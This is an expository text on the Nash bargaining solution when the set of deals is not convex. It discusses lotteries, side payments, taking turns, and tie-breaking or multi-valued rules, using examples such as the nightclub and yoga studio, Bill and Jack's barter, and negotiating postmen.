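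An L-shaped set shows why a rule cannot always be both continuous and Pareto optimal. *Rational Bargaining* uses a square with its upper right corner cut out. If the square has sides of length 1 and a quarter of it is missing, the only Pareto optimal points are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which tie for the largest product. Suppose a rule picks (1, 0.5), at the end of the L's horizontal arm, and that arm is then gradually shortened, so that its corner moves to (0.9, 0.5), then (0.8, 0.5), and so on. Until the arm is gone, the only Pareto optimal points are this moving corner and (0.5, 1). They are always at least half a unit apart, so a continuous rule that picks only Pareto optimal points has to stay with the moving corner. But when the arm is gone, the corner has reached (0.5, 0.5), and (0.5, 1) is better for one party and no worse for the other. The rule must therefore either jump to (0.5, 1)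 or pick a point that is not Pareto optimal. If the rule had picked (0.5, 1) at the start, shortening the vertical arm would cause the same problem.

When the heirs cannot divide or sell the house, any arbitrator who considers how much each of them wants it must at some point switch it from one heir to the other, so the Nash product is not the only cause of the jump.

The Nice-or-Die domain also breaks the guarantee that each of two parties gets at least half of its best gain. Whichever selfish offer wins, the other program gets 160 out of a possible 1,000, or 16 per cent. The guarantee came from the inequality for the sum of ratios, whose proof moved a small fraction of the way from the Nash solution towards another deal. That proof doesn't work in this domain because there are no deals between the offers. Switching from B's favourite to A's favourite multiplies A's gain by 6.25 and B's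 by 0.16. These ratios add up to 6.41, but the inequality allows at most 2. Switching from B's favourite to the nice offer also exceeds that limit, with a sum of about 2.17.

Without convexity, the Nash solution does not guarantee each party any fixed positive fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the only possible deals are (1, 1000) and (30, 30). The first has the larger product, 1,000 against 900, so the Nash solution uniquely selects it, and the first party gets a thirtieth of what it could have had. More extreme numbers can make this fraction arbitrarily small.

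### When equal treatment means waste

Nash's symmetry condition can also conflict with Pareto optimality. *Rational Bargaining* gives an example with only three points: (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Swapping the two parties' payoffs leaves the set unchanged, so symmetry requires the parties to gain equally. They do so only at (0, 0), where both get nothing, but both would get at least 0.9 at either of the other points. No rule can therefore satisfy both symmetry and weak Pareto optimality on this set.

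Free disposal makes the conflict milder. If the parties can throw utility away, they can reach (0.9, 0.9), which is weakly Pareto optimal. This is still wasteful, since either party could gain 0.1 without the other losing anything.

*Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) splits Nash's symmetry condition into two requirements. *Anonymity* means that the parties' identities don't matter, so a rule that accepts a point in a symmetric set must also accept its mirror image. *Equity* means that the parties gain equally. If the rule can pick only one point, anonymity implies equity, because that point must be its own mirror image. But a rule that can pick several points may accept both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), which satisfies anonymity but not equity. Kaneko's 1980 extension of Nash's rule works this way, and *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) also studies rules that can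 pick several outcomes.

The alternative is to pick one of the tied deals and accept that the choice favours somebody. Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, state that any rule of this kind violates symmetry, continuity and IIA. They are right about symmetry and continuity but wrong about IIA. A rule that settles every tie in Bill's favour satisfies IIA, because removing some of the other deals does not change which of the tied deals is best for Bill.

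*An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) describes a trade-off on non-convex sets between having a unique answer and having one that is fully Pareto optimal. The paper's own rule gives a unique answer that is only weakly Pareto optimal. But the rule above, which settles every tie in Bill's favour, gives a unique answer that is fully Pareto optimal. The trade-off arises only if the rule must also treat the parties alike or avoid jumps.

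### Why Nash's square no longer works

Without convexity, Nash's original proof can fail even if only one deal has the largest product. Nash changed the units so that this deal was at (1, 1), then enclosed the feasible set in a square below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. This step relies on convexity because, if a convex set contained both (1, 1) and a point beyond the line, some deal between them would have a product above 1.

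Suppose a nightclub and a yoga studio share a building and must agree how loud the music will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. At volume v, the club gains 100v and the studio gains 100(1 − v)². The first increase in volume harms the studio most. The product of their gains reaches its maximum only at v = 1/3, where the club gains about 33 and the studio about 44.

If we change the units so that this point becomes (1, 1), silence becomes (0, 2.25) and full volume becomes (3, 0). Both lie beyond the line. A point a short way along the segment from (1, 1) to either of them would have a larger product, but no volume setting produces it. Another square would not help, because any symmetric convex set that contains (3, 0) must also contain (0, 3) and their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), which is better for both parties than (1, 1). The club and the studio get only 33 and 44 per cent of their best gains, so the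 one-half guarantee fails for both.

For Bill and Jack, the square still works without lotteries, because none of their deals lies beyond the line.

The proof works for the club and the studio if we enclose their set in a symmetric set that is not convex, most simply by adding the set's mirror image. No point in the combined set has a product above 1, so none is better for both parties than (1, 1), and every other point with equal gains is worse for both. Symmetry and weak Pareto optimality therefore select (1, 1) from the combined set, and IIA makes it the answer for the original set. The same argument works for any compact set in which a single deal has the highest product and benefits both parties. Conley and Wilkie credit Foster and Vohra (1988) with a version of Nash's theorem for non-convex sets on which his rule gives a unique answer.

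If two deals tie, however, the same argument can be used to select either one. In the Nice-or-Die domain, dividing A's gains by 160 and B's by 1,000 turns B's favourite into (1, 1), the nice offer into roughly (1.87, 0.30), and A's favourite into (6.25, 0.16). After we add the mirror images of these points, only (1, 1) and disagreement give equal gains, and both programs do better at (1, 1) than at disagreement. Nash's four conditions therefore select B's favourite. If we instead choose units that turn A's favourite into (1, 1), the same steps select A's favourite.

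The nice offer also follows from a shorter proof. The domain is symmetric in its original units, and the nice offer is the only one with equal gains, so symmetry and weak Pareto optimality select it directly. The four conditions therefore lead to three different answers to the same problem, so no rule that picks a single point can meet all four on every finite set.

### Where such sets come from

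Indivisible goods are the most obvious source of gaps in the set of deals, and Conley and Wilkie mention them first. The gaps matter less when there are many items of small value, because the possible deals tend to lie close together and tied deals are usually similar. If the goods are a house and a piano, tied deals may be very different.

Conley and Wilkie also mention strong *externalities*, which are effects of one party's activity on another. For example, moderate noise suits neither the nightclub nor the yoga studio well, so compromises on volume give them less than the average of their payoffs from silence and full volume. The set of deals is therefore not convex, even though the volume can vary continuously.

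A third source of non-convexity is a market with two sellers whose costs differ. Xu and Yoshihara name Bishop (1960) as one of the first to notice this. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product at price p, and each unit costs firm A nothing and firm B 40. If A had the market to itself, it would charge 50 and earn 2,500. B on its own would charge 70 and earn 900. A deal between them sets a common price and how much each will sell. If A earns 1,250, half of its maximum, B can earn at most about 395, at a price of about 64. The point halfway between the two monopoly outcomes would give A 1,250 and B 450, which no deal can achieve, so the set is not convex.

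This problem arises because both firms must sell at the same price. A prefers 50 and B prefers 70, so at least one has to sell at a price that does not suit it. If their costs were equal, both would want the same price, and they could divide the largest possible profit in any proportion. The difference in costs would also not matter if A could pay B, because A could supply the whole market at a price of 50 and share the 2,500 profit with B. Bishop warned that Nash's solution for convex sets does not apply to such firms if the rules prohibit side payments.

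## First answer: allow lotteries or payments

Two parties can agree to toss a coin just as they can agree to swap a book for a pen. Once lotteries count as deals, the feasible set is convex and Nash's theorem applies unchanged. Nash himself remarked that a "fair bargain" might be an agreement to let chance decide which party gains in the end.

Parties who meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions have no reason to object to a lottery as such, because a lottery worth 4.5 to Bill is as good to him as a sure deal worth 4.5.

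### Nash's barter without the pen

Lotteries do not change the answer in Nash's example with nine goods, but they would if Jack had no pen to trade. Four pairs of gains would then be Pareto optimal among the deals that involve no lottery and leave neither man worse off.

| Bill gives | Jack gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Toy, knife | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Book, whip | Toy, knife | 6 | 3 | 18 |
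| Book, whip, bat | Toy, knife | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Book, whip, ball, bat | Toy, knife | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The best sure deal has gains of 4 and 5. Now suppose the men agree to this deal but let Bill keep the whip with probability q. The whip is worth 2 to each of them, so the product of their average gains is

(4 + 2q)(5 − 2q) = 20 + 2q − 4q².

The product of their average gains is largest at q = 1/4, where each man gains 4.5 on average and the product is 20.25. They could run this lottery by drawing a card from a shuffled pack and leaving the whip with Bill if it is a heart. No other lottery has a larger product, because the two men's gains can never add up to more than 9, and two numbers that add up to 9 have a product of at most 20.25. The gains add up to 9 when the book, the toy and the knife each go to the man who values it more.

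Jack is worse off than before, since the best sure deal gave him 5. He has no reason to refuse a lottery worth the same to him as a sure deal, but he has a reason to want lotteries banned before the bargaining begins. So even two consistent people can disagree about whether to make the set convex.

In the Nice-or-Die domain, a fair coin toss between the two selfish offers gives each program an average of 580, much better than the 299 each would get from the nice offer. The product is 336,400, more than twice that of either selfish offer. Each program also gets more than half of its best possible gain, as guaranteed for convex sets.

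Lotteries help most when no sure deal benefits both parties. If the two heirs have only a house to divide, every sure deal leaves at least one of them with nothing, so the product of their gains is zero. Suppose the house is worth *a* to the first heir and *b* to the second, and the first gets it with probability *p*. The product of their average gains is then *pa* × (1 − *p*)*b*, which is largest at *p* = 1/2 whatever *a* and *b* are. The Nash solution is therefore a fair coin toss, even if one heir wants the house far more than the other.

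### Postmen who toss coins

Software agents often bargain over whole tasks, so they face the same gaps. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) describes two postmen who can exchange letters before leaving the post office. Each postman's utility from a deal is the distance it saves him compared with delivering his own letters.

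Suppose each of them has one letter for the same house, a walk of 10 metres there and back. One of them should carry both letters, but he then saves nothing while the other saves 10 metres. The product of their savings is therefore zero whichever of them goes. If they toss a coin to decide who goes, each saves 5 metres on average.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein called an agreement of this kind a *mixed deal*. The postmen agree on one division of the letters and a probability p of carrying it out. Otherwise, they swap roles. In an *all-or-nothing deal*, one postman delivers everything and the other goes home.

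Surprisingly, the postmen never need any other kind of deal to reach the largest product. Let c₁ and c₂ be the distances they would walk alone, and C the distance one postman must walk to deliver all the letters. However they divide the letters, their two routes together are at least as long as C, because one man could walk both routes in turn. Their total saving is therefore largest, at c₁ + c₂ − C, when one man does all the work. The lottery over who does it can divide this saving in different proportions, and the product is largest when they share it equally. That happens when the first postman does the work with probability

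p = (C + c₁ − c₂) / 2C.

In another of their examples, the postmen would walk 6 and 4 alone, but one of them could deliver all the letters by walking 7. The total saving is 3, so each should save 1.5. The first postman does the round with probability 9/14, so he walks 4.5 on average and the other walks 2.5.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, extended this result to other shared work, such as database queries that two programs can answer together. They defined a *product maximising mechanism* as bargaining rules and a strategy that together lead both agents to the deal with the largest product. If one agent uses the strategy, the other agent's designer must have nothing to gain by programming a different one. They treated Nash's solution as a reasonable outcome but did not assume that the set of deals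 is convex. For two agents whose tasks never take more work together than separately, they proved that any such mechanism over mixed deals divides the gains equally.

Finishing time can matter as well as expected distance. Zlotkin and Rosenschein noted that two postmen who share the letters may finish sooner than one who carries them all. If both had to wait at the post office until the last delivery, even a postman with no letters to carry might prefer to share the work.

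Lotteries can also reduce the gain from lying. In an example from the 1989 paper, postmen A and B would each walk 8 alone, and one round of 8 covers all the letters. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the round and each saves 4 on average. But A could hide a letter for a house right next to the post office, which would make his walk alone seem to be only 6. Without lotteries, the only efficient deal that harms neither postman is for B to deliver all the letters he knows about. A then walks 2 to deliver the hidden letter and saves 6. With lotteries, A must do the whole round with probability 3/8, so he walks 4.25 on average and saves only 3.75, less than the 4 he would save by telling the truth.

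Other lies still benefit the liar. In the example with walks of 6 and 4, the first postman could invent a letter for a house that adds nothing to his own walk but lengthens the joint round from 7 to 9. He will write the letter if the other man has to deliver it, and skip the house otherwise. Zlotkin and Rosenschein calculated that this raises his average saving from 1.5 to about 1.72 and cuts the other man's to 0.5.

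The postmen can always help each other, or at worst ignore each other. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, agents can also get in each other's way, like a husband and wife who both need the car. Even agents whose goals cannot all be met may gain by cooperating up to a certain point.

### Payments and turns

Payments can fill the gaps without a lottery. If each party's utility rises in proportion to its money, at least for the sums involved, a payment moves utility from one party to the other at a fixed rate. In the Nash solution, the parties then choose the swap with the largest total gain, measured in money, and use a payment to divide that gain equally.

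Weiß and Helmedag worked this out for all nine of Bill and Jack's goods. Bill gives Jack only the book, receives the pen, toy and knife, and pays Jack 9. Each man gains 9, and the product of their gains rises from 60 to 81. Bill can now keep the ball. Since the whip and the bat are each worth 2 to both men, he could also use them as part of the payment and pay only 5 in cash.

But Weiß and Helmedag point out that Bill might refuse to accept money, because he gained 12 from the barter. They also consider a version in which the barter deal is the starting point for a second negotiation. Money then adds only 1 to the total gain, and the men split that 1 equally, for gains of 12.5 and 5.5. Which version is right depends on what happens if the men cannot agree on a price. Bill should get 12.5 if the barter would go ahead anyway, but if each man would keep his original goods, Nash's conditions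 imply an equal split of the total gain.

If the parties can afford it, a payment is often better than a coin toss. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 to one heir and $200,000 to the other. A coin toss for the house is worth $150,000 to the first and $100,000 to the second. If the first heir instead takes the house and pays the second $150,000, each gains $150,000 compared with getting nothing. The total gain is larger than with a coin toss because the house always goes to the heir who values it more.

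This requires the first heir to have $150,000, and money to matter about equally to both heirs at every level of wealth. If the payment would leave the first heir almost penniless, losing the last dollars would hurt much more than losing the first. For each allocation of the goods, the possible gains then form a curve as the payment varies. These curves can cross, which may leave a dent in the feasible set. The law may also ban some parties from making payments, like the firms in Bishop's example.

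Parties who face the same choice repeatedly can take turns instead of holding a lottery, using each option as often as the lottery would have picked it. The nightclub and the yoga studio could alternate between evenings at full volume and evenings of silence. Each would gain an average of 50 per evening, compared with 33 for the club and 44 for the studio at the best constant volume. Bill and Jack could get the same average gains as from their lottery if Bill had the whip one week in four, provided that the value each man places on a week with the whip doesn't depend on when it comes.

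Taking turns also requires patience, because whoever goes second has to wait. If two programs in the Nice-or-Die domain could alternate forever, but each valued every round 10 per cent less than the one before, the program that went first would average about 602 and the other about 558. The first program might also quit after its turn.

### After the coin has landed

Conley and Wilkie reject the view that lotteries make convexity harmless. They write that people do not leave "the bargaining table with lotteries in their pockets", because what they take home is the result. In their example, two identical free people toss a coin to decide who will be the other's slave. If being the master is worth 10, being the slave −6, and both staying free 0, the toss has an expected value of 2 for each person, so both prefer it to freedom. The toss treats them equally, but it leaves one of them a slave.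 Conley and Wilkie argue that nobody would call this result egalitarian, and that the slave could hardly accept it as fair.

Anyone who uses the Nash solution to recommend fair deals must therefore decide whether fairness applies to people's chances or to their results. The coin toss over slavery is fair only by the first standard. The distinction matters less if the same parties bargain often. Over 100 coin tosses in the Nice-or-Die domain, each program's expected total would be 58,000, with a typical deviation of about 4,200, or 7 per cent. The distinction matters most for a single decision, such as one about a house.

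Conley and Wilkie also object that the loser may break the agreement. The slave in their example is worse off than with no agreement and will walk away unless a binding contract prevents it. They quote the economist Ken Binmore, who concludes that convexity is "a substantive assumption rather than a near tautology". The postmen face the same difficulty, because the second postman would walk 4 alone but has to walk 7 if he loses the draw.

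Nash's model already assumes binding agreements, so this objection does not apply to it directly. Zlotkin and Rosenschein likewise assumed in 1989 that each postman can check whether the other has kept his promise, and in 1996 that some outside authority can enforce the deal. But a lottery needs enforcement more often than a simple swap. When Bill and Jack exchange a book for a knife on the spot, neither has a promise left to break. With a lottery over the whip, they could hand the whip to a friend before drawing the card, so that the loser can't withhold it.

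The parties can also avoid much of the problem by restricting lotteries to deals that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. This set is still convex, so Nash's theorem applies if some deal or lottery in it benefits both parties. The restriction would exclude the coin toss over slavery and the lottery between the postmen who would walk 6 and 4. It would allow the lottery over the whip, since Bill gains at least 4 and Jack at least 3 whatever the outcome. It would also allow the coin toss in the Nice-or-Die domain, where the loser still gets 160. The loser might want to reopen the negotiation in the hope of another toss, but would gain nothing by ending it.

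### Whether both sides can trust the coin

If Bill draws the card in private and says it was a heart, Jack can't check. People in the same room can draw the card in front of each other. Programs that communicate over a network need another method, which cryptography provides.

For a lottery with a chance of 1/4, each man's program picks a number from 0 to 3. Jack's program attaches a long random string to its number, scrambles the two together, and sends the result. The string keeps Bill's program from working out the number by trying all four possibilities. Bill's program then sends its own number openly. Jack's program reveals its number and the string, and Bill's program checks that they match the scrambled version. Bill keeps the whip if the two numbers add up to 0 or 4. Whatever number one program picks, exactly one of the other's four choices gives such a total, so the chance is 1/4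 as long as at least one program picks at random.

Jack's program gets the result first and could withhold a losing number, so the contract can give Bill the whip if Jack's program does not answer in time. The method proves that the draw was fair, but the parties still need a way to make the loser comply with the result.

### Parties who do not average

Lotteries make the feasible set convex only if the parties value them at the average of their prizes, and people like those in Allais's example do not. In the economist Menahem Yaari's theory, people value money in proportion to the amount but distort the probabilities, and a cautious person gives too much weight to bad results.

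Suppose the numbers in the Nice-or-Die domain are amounts of money, and both sides give the better result of a fair coin toss a weight of only 1/4. The toss is then worth 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 160 = 370 to each instead of 580, but they would still prefer it to the nice offer. If the weight fell below about 1/6, they would prefer the nice offer, and allowing lotteries would not help them. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002) applies Yaari's theory to Nash's problem and finds that the bargain involves chance only when the parties like risk.

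*On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension* (Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson, 1992) redefined Nash's solution so that it no longer depends on this kind of averaging. According to Grant and Kajii's *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, the new version starts from the possible deals and each party's preferences among lotteries over those deals and disagreement. A deal is the solution if it survives every objection in which one party demands a different deal and is willing to accept some risk of a breakdown to get it. The objection fails if the other party would rather insist on the original deal, at the same risk, than give in.

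Nash's original deal gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Jack might object and demand the deal that gives Bill 6 and Jack 7. With a 25 per cent risk of breakdown, his demand is worth 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 to him, which is more than 5. But at the same risk, insisting on Nash's deal is worth 0.75 × 12 = 9 to Bill, while giving in is worth only 6, so Jack's objection fails.

For parties who maximise expected utility, this test selects the deal with the largest product. It also makes sense for other parties, because it depends only on which lotteries they prefer. Its lotteries describe the risk that talks break down, so even people who would never settle a dispute by tossing a coin can apply it. For parties who don't maximise expected utility, however, there may be no deal that passes the test, or more than one. *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes* (Hanany and Safra, 2000)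 works out under which preferences such a deal exists and when there is only one.

Programs are easier to fit to Nash's assumptions than people are. Zlotkin and Rosenschein argue that a program can have a clearly defined and consistent attitude to risk, and their postmen maximise expected utility because their designers built them to. But the programs' owners, who have to live with the result, may not value lotteries in the same way.

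### Whether a rational arbitrator would toss a coin

Philipp Peitler, an economist at the University of Vienna, argues in *Rational Bargaining* that the Nash solution conflicts with the very theory of rational choice that Nash relied on. Suppose an arbitrator has to give a single indivisible item to one of two people. Write a₁ for giving it to the first, a₂ for giving it to the second, and u for the arbitrator's own utility. If the arbitrator meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a fair coin toss is worth

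½ u(a₁) + ½ u(a₂).

An average cannot be larger than both numbers being averaged. A rational arbitrator might therefore be indifferent between the toss and its two results, but could never strictly prefer the toss to both. Nash's rule picks the toss over both results, so no rational arbitrator could have the preferences it implies.

Peitler turns this into a condition called *no benefit of randomisation*. If a rule picks a deal from a set S when lotteries are unavailable, it must still accept that deal when they become available:

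f(S) ⊆ f(conv S),

where conv S is the convex hull of S and f may pick several points. Nash's rule fails this test in the barter without the pen. It picks gains of 4 and 5 if there are no lotteries, but only 4.5 and 4.5 if there are. The condition places no restriction on rules that apply only to convex sets, which is why the conflict does not show up in Nash's own setting. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also fails the test when extended to non-convex sets. Peitler proposes a rule that passes it by adding up rescaled gains instead of multiplying them.

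The usual reply is that a coin toss can be fairer than either of its results. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used this idea against Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of people's welfare. Suppose it would be equally good for either heir to get the house. On Harsanyi's assumptions, tossing a coin is then no better than giving the house to the first heir. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second heir a chance. Philosophers and economists call this *ex ante* fairness, or fairness before anyone knows the result.

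Someone who agrees with Diamond has to give up part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for the arbitrator, though not for the heirs. Epstein and Segal showed in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992) that this need not lead to arbitrary choices. They replaced Harsanyi's assumptions with others that allow a concern for ex ante fairness, and derived a measure of social welfare that is quadratic in people's utilities. With two parties, the product of their expected gains is also quadratic. An arbitrator who maximises this product ranks every lottery consistently, and ranks a fair toss for the house above giving it to either heir.

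Peitler replies that the appeal of the coin comes at least partly from considerations that the example should leave out. People may care about the procedure. The losing heir may feel better after a public toss than if the arbitrator had just given the house to the winner, and the winner may enjoy the house more. If so, a public toss is a different deal with higher utilities, and a rational arbitrator can prefer it. To test the theory, one has to imagine the arbitrator tossing the coin in secret. A coin is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Peitler accepts both uses, since neither requires an arbitrator to think the toss is better than its results.

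The secret coin isolates what the two sides disagree about. If the second heir never learns that there was a toss, Peitler sees nothing that could make the toss better than giving the house to the first heir directly. A defender of Diamond can answer that the second heir had a real chance, whether or not she knew about it, but then has to explain why the arbitrator should not toss again once the coin has landed, since a new toss would give the loser another chance. The natural answer is that the loser has already had her fair chance, but this means that the arbitrator must consider how a situation came about as well as what can happen next.

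Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in more than 94.5 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence about coin tosses. Arbitrators usually rule for one side because they think it has the better claim, but the two people in Peitler's example have equally good claims.

His argument also assumes that a bargain should look like the choice of one rational person. *Fair Bargains* describes an interpretation in which Nash's conditions are those of a fair arbitrator, but it also quotes Binmore's complaint that some authors misunderstand Nash's motives. If the Nash solution instead describes what two people would agree to, nobody has to prefer the coin toss to both of its results. Each heir prefers the toss to the other's getting the house, and accepts it because the other will not simply give up the house. Both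 heirs meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions throughout.

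## Second answer: keep the product and accept or break ties

Parties who cannot use lotteries or payments can still compare their deals by the Nash product, but more than one deal can have the largest product. Some economists who keep the product let the rule select several deals as equally good. Others add a way to break ties so that the rule selects only one.

### Letting the rule name several deals

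Let F(S) be the set of deals that a rule picks from S, with the disagreement point at zero. Pareto optimality now applies to every deal in F(S), and scale invariance still requires the rule to pick the same deals, converted to the new units, when the units change. Anonymity replaces symmetry and requires that if S is its own mirror image and the rule picks (a, b), it also picks (b, a).

IIA becomes a condition on the whole set of picked deals. If S is part of T and contains at least one deal that the rule picks from T, then

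F(S) = F(T) ∩ S.

When deals are removed from the set, the rule must keep every picked deal that is still available and may not add any. In the Nice-or-Die domain, the product rule picks both selfish offers from the full set of three. It must still pick both if the nice offer is removed, and only A's favourite if B's favourite is removed.

Mamoru Kaneko proved in 1980 that, on all compact sets with free disposal, the only rule that meets these four conditions and a continuity condition is the one that picks every deal with the largest product. Xu and Yoshihara showed that the continuity condition is unnecessary. They circulated their proof in 2004, published the theorem in 2006 and issued a corrigendum in 2007.

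For two parties, the proof starts with two deals that have the same product, such as (3, 12) and (9, 4). Multiplying the second party's utility by 3/4 turns them into (3, 9) and (9, 3), which are mirror images. If no other deal is Pareto optimal, the rule must pick at least one of them, so by anonymity it picks both. By scale invariance, it also picks both in the original units. A suitable change of units turns any two deals with equal products into mirror images, so the rule treats all such pairs as ties.

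The rule picks (3, 12) over a deal with a smaller product, such as (8, 4). If we raise (8, 4) to (9, 4), its product equals that of (3, 12), and the rule picks both. Free disposal means that (8, 4) is still available. If we then remove only (9, 4), IIA requires the rule to keep what remains of its earlier choice, which is (3, 12). So whenever two deals have different products, the rule picks the one with the larger product.

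The result for larger sets follows from IIA. Suppose the rule picked a deal whose product was not the largest. If we shrank the set to that deal, a deal with the largest product, and whatever lies below them, the rule would still have to pick the deal with the smaller product, which we have just ruled out. The rule also cannot pick only one of two tied deals, because shrinking the set to those two would break the tie between them.

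Xu and Yoshihara's 2004 version raised only one party's gain in the second step, which cannot work if the other party gains nothing. Their 2020 survey avoids this by raising both gains.

All four conditions are necessary. For each one, Xu and Yoshihara gave a different rule that breaks it and meets the other three.

| Rule for two parties | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Pick every feasible deal | Pareto optimality |
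| Maximise the first party's gain squared times the second's | Anonymity |
| Maximise the sum of the gains | Scale invariance |
| Pick every Pareto optimal deal | IIA |

### Finite sets

The comparison of (3, 12) with (8, 4) used free disposal, which a finite set of deals does not have, but the argument also works with three deals, (3, 12), (9, 4) and (8, 4). The rule cannot pick (8, 4), because (9, 4) is better for one party and no worse for the other. It must pick both of the other deals, because if it picked only one, it would still pick only that one after (8, 4) was removed, and the two are tied. Removing (9, 4) from the original three then leaves (3, 12) as the only choice. The theorem therefore covers two heirs who must divide a house and a piano, as long as some division benefits both.

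Some writers on software agents have wrongly claimed that no earlier bargaining rule covered finite sets. In *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite* (1998), Marco Mariotti characterised the product rule on a domain that includes finite sets. According to Xu and Yoshihara's survey, Nagahisa and Tanaka did the same for a version of Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule in 2002.

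In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti derived the product rule from scale invariance and a condition called *Suppes-Sen proofness*, without assuming IIA. On sets with free disposal, the condition forbids picking a deal if another feasible deal is better than that deal's mirror image. An arbitrator who does not care which party gets which gain should accept this condition, since to them the mirror image is as good as the original.

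Bill and Jack's barter shows how the two conditions work together. Nash's deal gives them gains of 12 and 5, and another deal gives them 14 and 4. If we multiply Jack's utilities by 2.9, the gains become 12 and 14.5 in Nash's deal and 14 and 11.6 in the other. The other deal's mirror image gives 11.6 and 14, which is worse for both men than Nash's deal, so the rule cannot pick the other deal. Units that allow this argument exist whenever one deal has a larger product than another. Someone who rejects IIA can therefore still arrive at the product, but must accept comparing Bill's gain with Jack's in units chosen for the purpose.

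### What continuity means for a set of answers

Kaneko's continuity condition says that if a series of problems approaches a final problem, and deals picked from each approach a limit, that limit must be among the deals the rule picks from the final problem. The product rule meets this condition even on the L-shaped set, where no rule that picks a single deal can be both continuous and Pareto optimal. The product rule picks only the end of the longer arm while the other is slightly shorter, and picks both ends when the arms become equal.

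Continuity in Kaneko's sense is weak, because the set of picked deals can suddenly grow or shrink. In the Nice-or-Die domain, a tiny change in one utility still cuts the choice from two offers to one, and one program loses by it.

The two programs also have to sign one of the tied offers. They could toss a coin, which Peitler accepts for breaking ties. But if they can enforce a coin toss, they can probably enforce other lotteries too, and then they need a reason not to use them. An arbitrator avoids this problem by tossing the coin first and announcing only the result, so the parties sign an ordinary deal.

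### Rules that always name one deal

Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, studied rules that always pick a single deal. He proved that if such a rule always gives every party a positive gain and satisfies scale invariance and IIA, it picks a deal with the largest weighted product, using the same weights for every problem. For two parties, the weights are the shares the rule gives them when they can have any gains that add up to at most 1.

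Zhou needed scale invariance only for convex sets. The nightclub and the yoga studio show why this is enough. Suppose a rule divides a sum equally between two parties but picks a volume of 0.5 for the club and the studio, with gains of 50 and 25. At a volume of 0.45, the gains are 45 and 30.25, and their product is larger. Consider the triangle of all gains that satisfy

u₁/45 + u₂/30.25 ≤ 2.

This is the equal-division problem in different units, so the rule picks (45, 30.25) from it. The triangle also contains (50, 25), for which the left-hand side is about 1.94. Now consider only the points in both the triangle and the feasible set of the club and the studio. By IIA, the rule must pick (45, 30.25) from these points because it picked that deal from the triangle. It must also pick (50, 25) because it picked that deal from the feasible set. It can pick only one, so it cannot have picked a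 volume of 0.5 from the feasible set.

The same argument excludes every volume except 1/3, where the product is largest. If a set of deals has gaps, there may be no slightly better deal nearby. One can then add a chain of intermediate deals, compare each with its neighbour, and use IIA to remove them.

A rule that breaks every tie in the same party's favour meets Zhou's conditions, despite Conley and Wilkie's claim that any such rule violates IIA. Both domains cover non-convex sets with free disposal, so they do not explain the disagreement. The rule violates symmetry only on non-convex sets. Convex sets have no ties, so on them the rule is the same as Nash's and treats the parties alike.

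Qin, Tan and Wong proved in 2017 that a rule for two parties must maximise the product and break ties always in favour of the same party if it always picks exactly one deal, gives both parties a positive gain, meets scale invariance and IIA, and divides a sum equally.

Breaking ties with a scale-invariant rule excludes compromises. Suppose the possible deals are (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1), which all have a product of 4. Moving from (1, 4) to (2, 2) doubles the first party's gain and halves the second's, and so does moving from (2, 2) to (4, 1). Scale invariance therefore requires the rule to treat both moves alike. If it ranks (2, 2) above (1, 4), it must also rank (4, 1) above (2, 2). Otherwise, it ranks (1, 4) above (2, 2). In both cases another deal ranks above (2, 2), which many arbitrators would consider the obvious choice.

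### Choosing the more equal deal

Xu and Yoshihara proposed the *equitable Nash solution* in 2019 to favour such compromises. It first finds the deals with the largest product. For each of these, it divides each party's gain by the best gain that party could have, and takes the smaller fraction. It then selects the deal in which this smaller fraction is largest.

In the example with (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1), each party's best gain is 4. The smaller fraction is 1/4 for the two extreme deals and 1/2 for (2, 2), so the rule picks (2, 2). If (4, 1) is removed, the first party's best gain drops to 2. The smaller fraction is then 1/2 for both remaining deals, so the rule picks both. This violates IIA, because removing a deal that the rule had not picked makes it pick (1, 4) as well.

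The equitable rule does not solve the Nice-or-Die domain either, because the two selfish offers are mirror images and still tie. The nice offer would give each program about 30 per cent of its best gain, but the rule excludes it because its Nash product is too small.

### Several products in sequence

With three or more parties, favouring one of them may not break every tie. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal can have gains of (4, 1, 2), (2, 1, 4) or (1, 4, 2). The product of the three gains is 8 in every deal. A rule could then compare the product of just Ann's and Cal's gains, which is 8 for the first two deals and 2 for the third. To choose between the first two, it could compare Ann's gains and pick the first deal.

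In *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Qin, Tan and Wong (2023) proved that this pattern is general. On a large family of domains, every rule that picks one deal and meets Zhou's conditions maximises weighted products in rounds, with each later round applied only to the deals that tied for highest in the one before. With n parties, at most n rounds are needed. The weights can always be chosen so that each later round leaves out at least one more party and the last depends on only one party's gain. The paper also shows how to work out the weights from the rule's choices in a few simple problems, which might help estimate them from real bargains.

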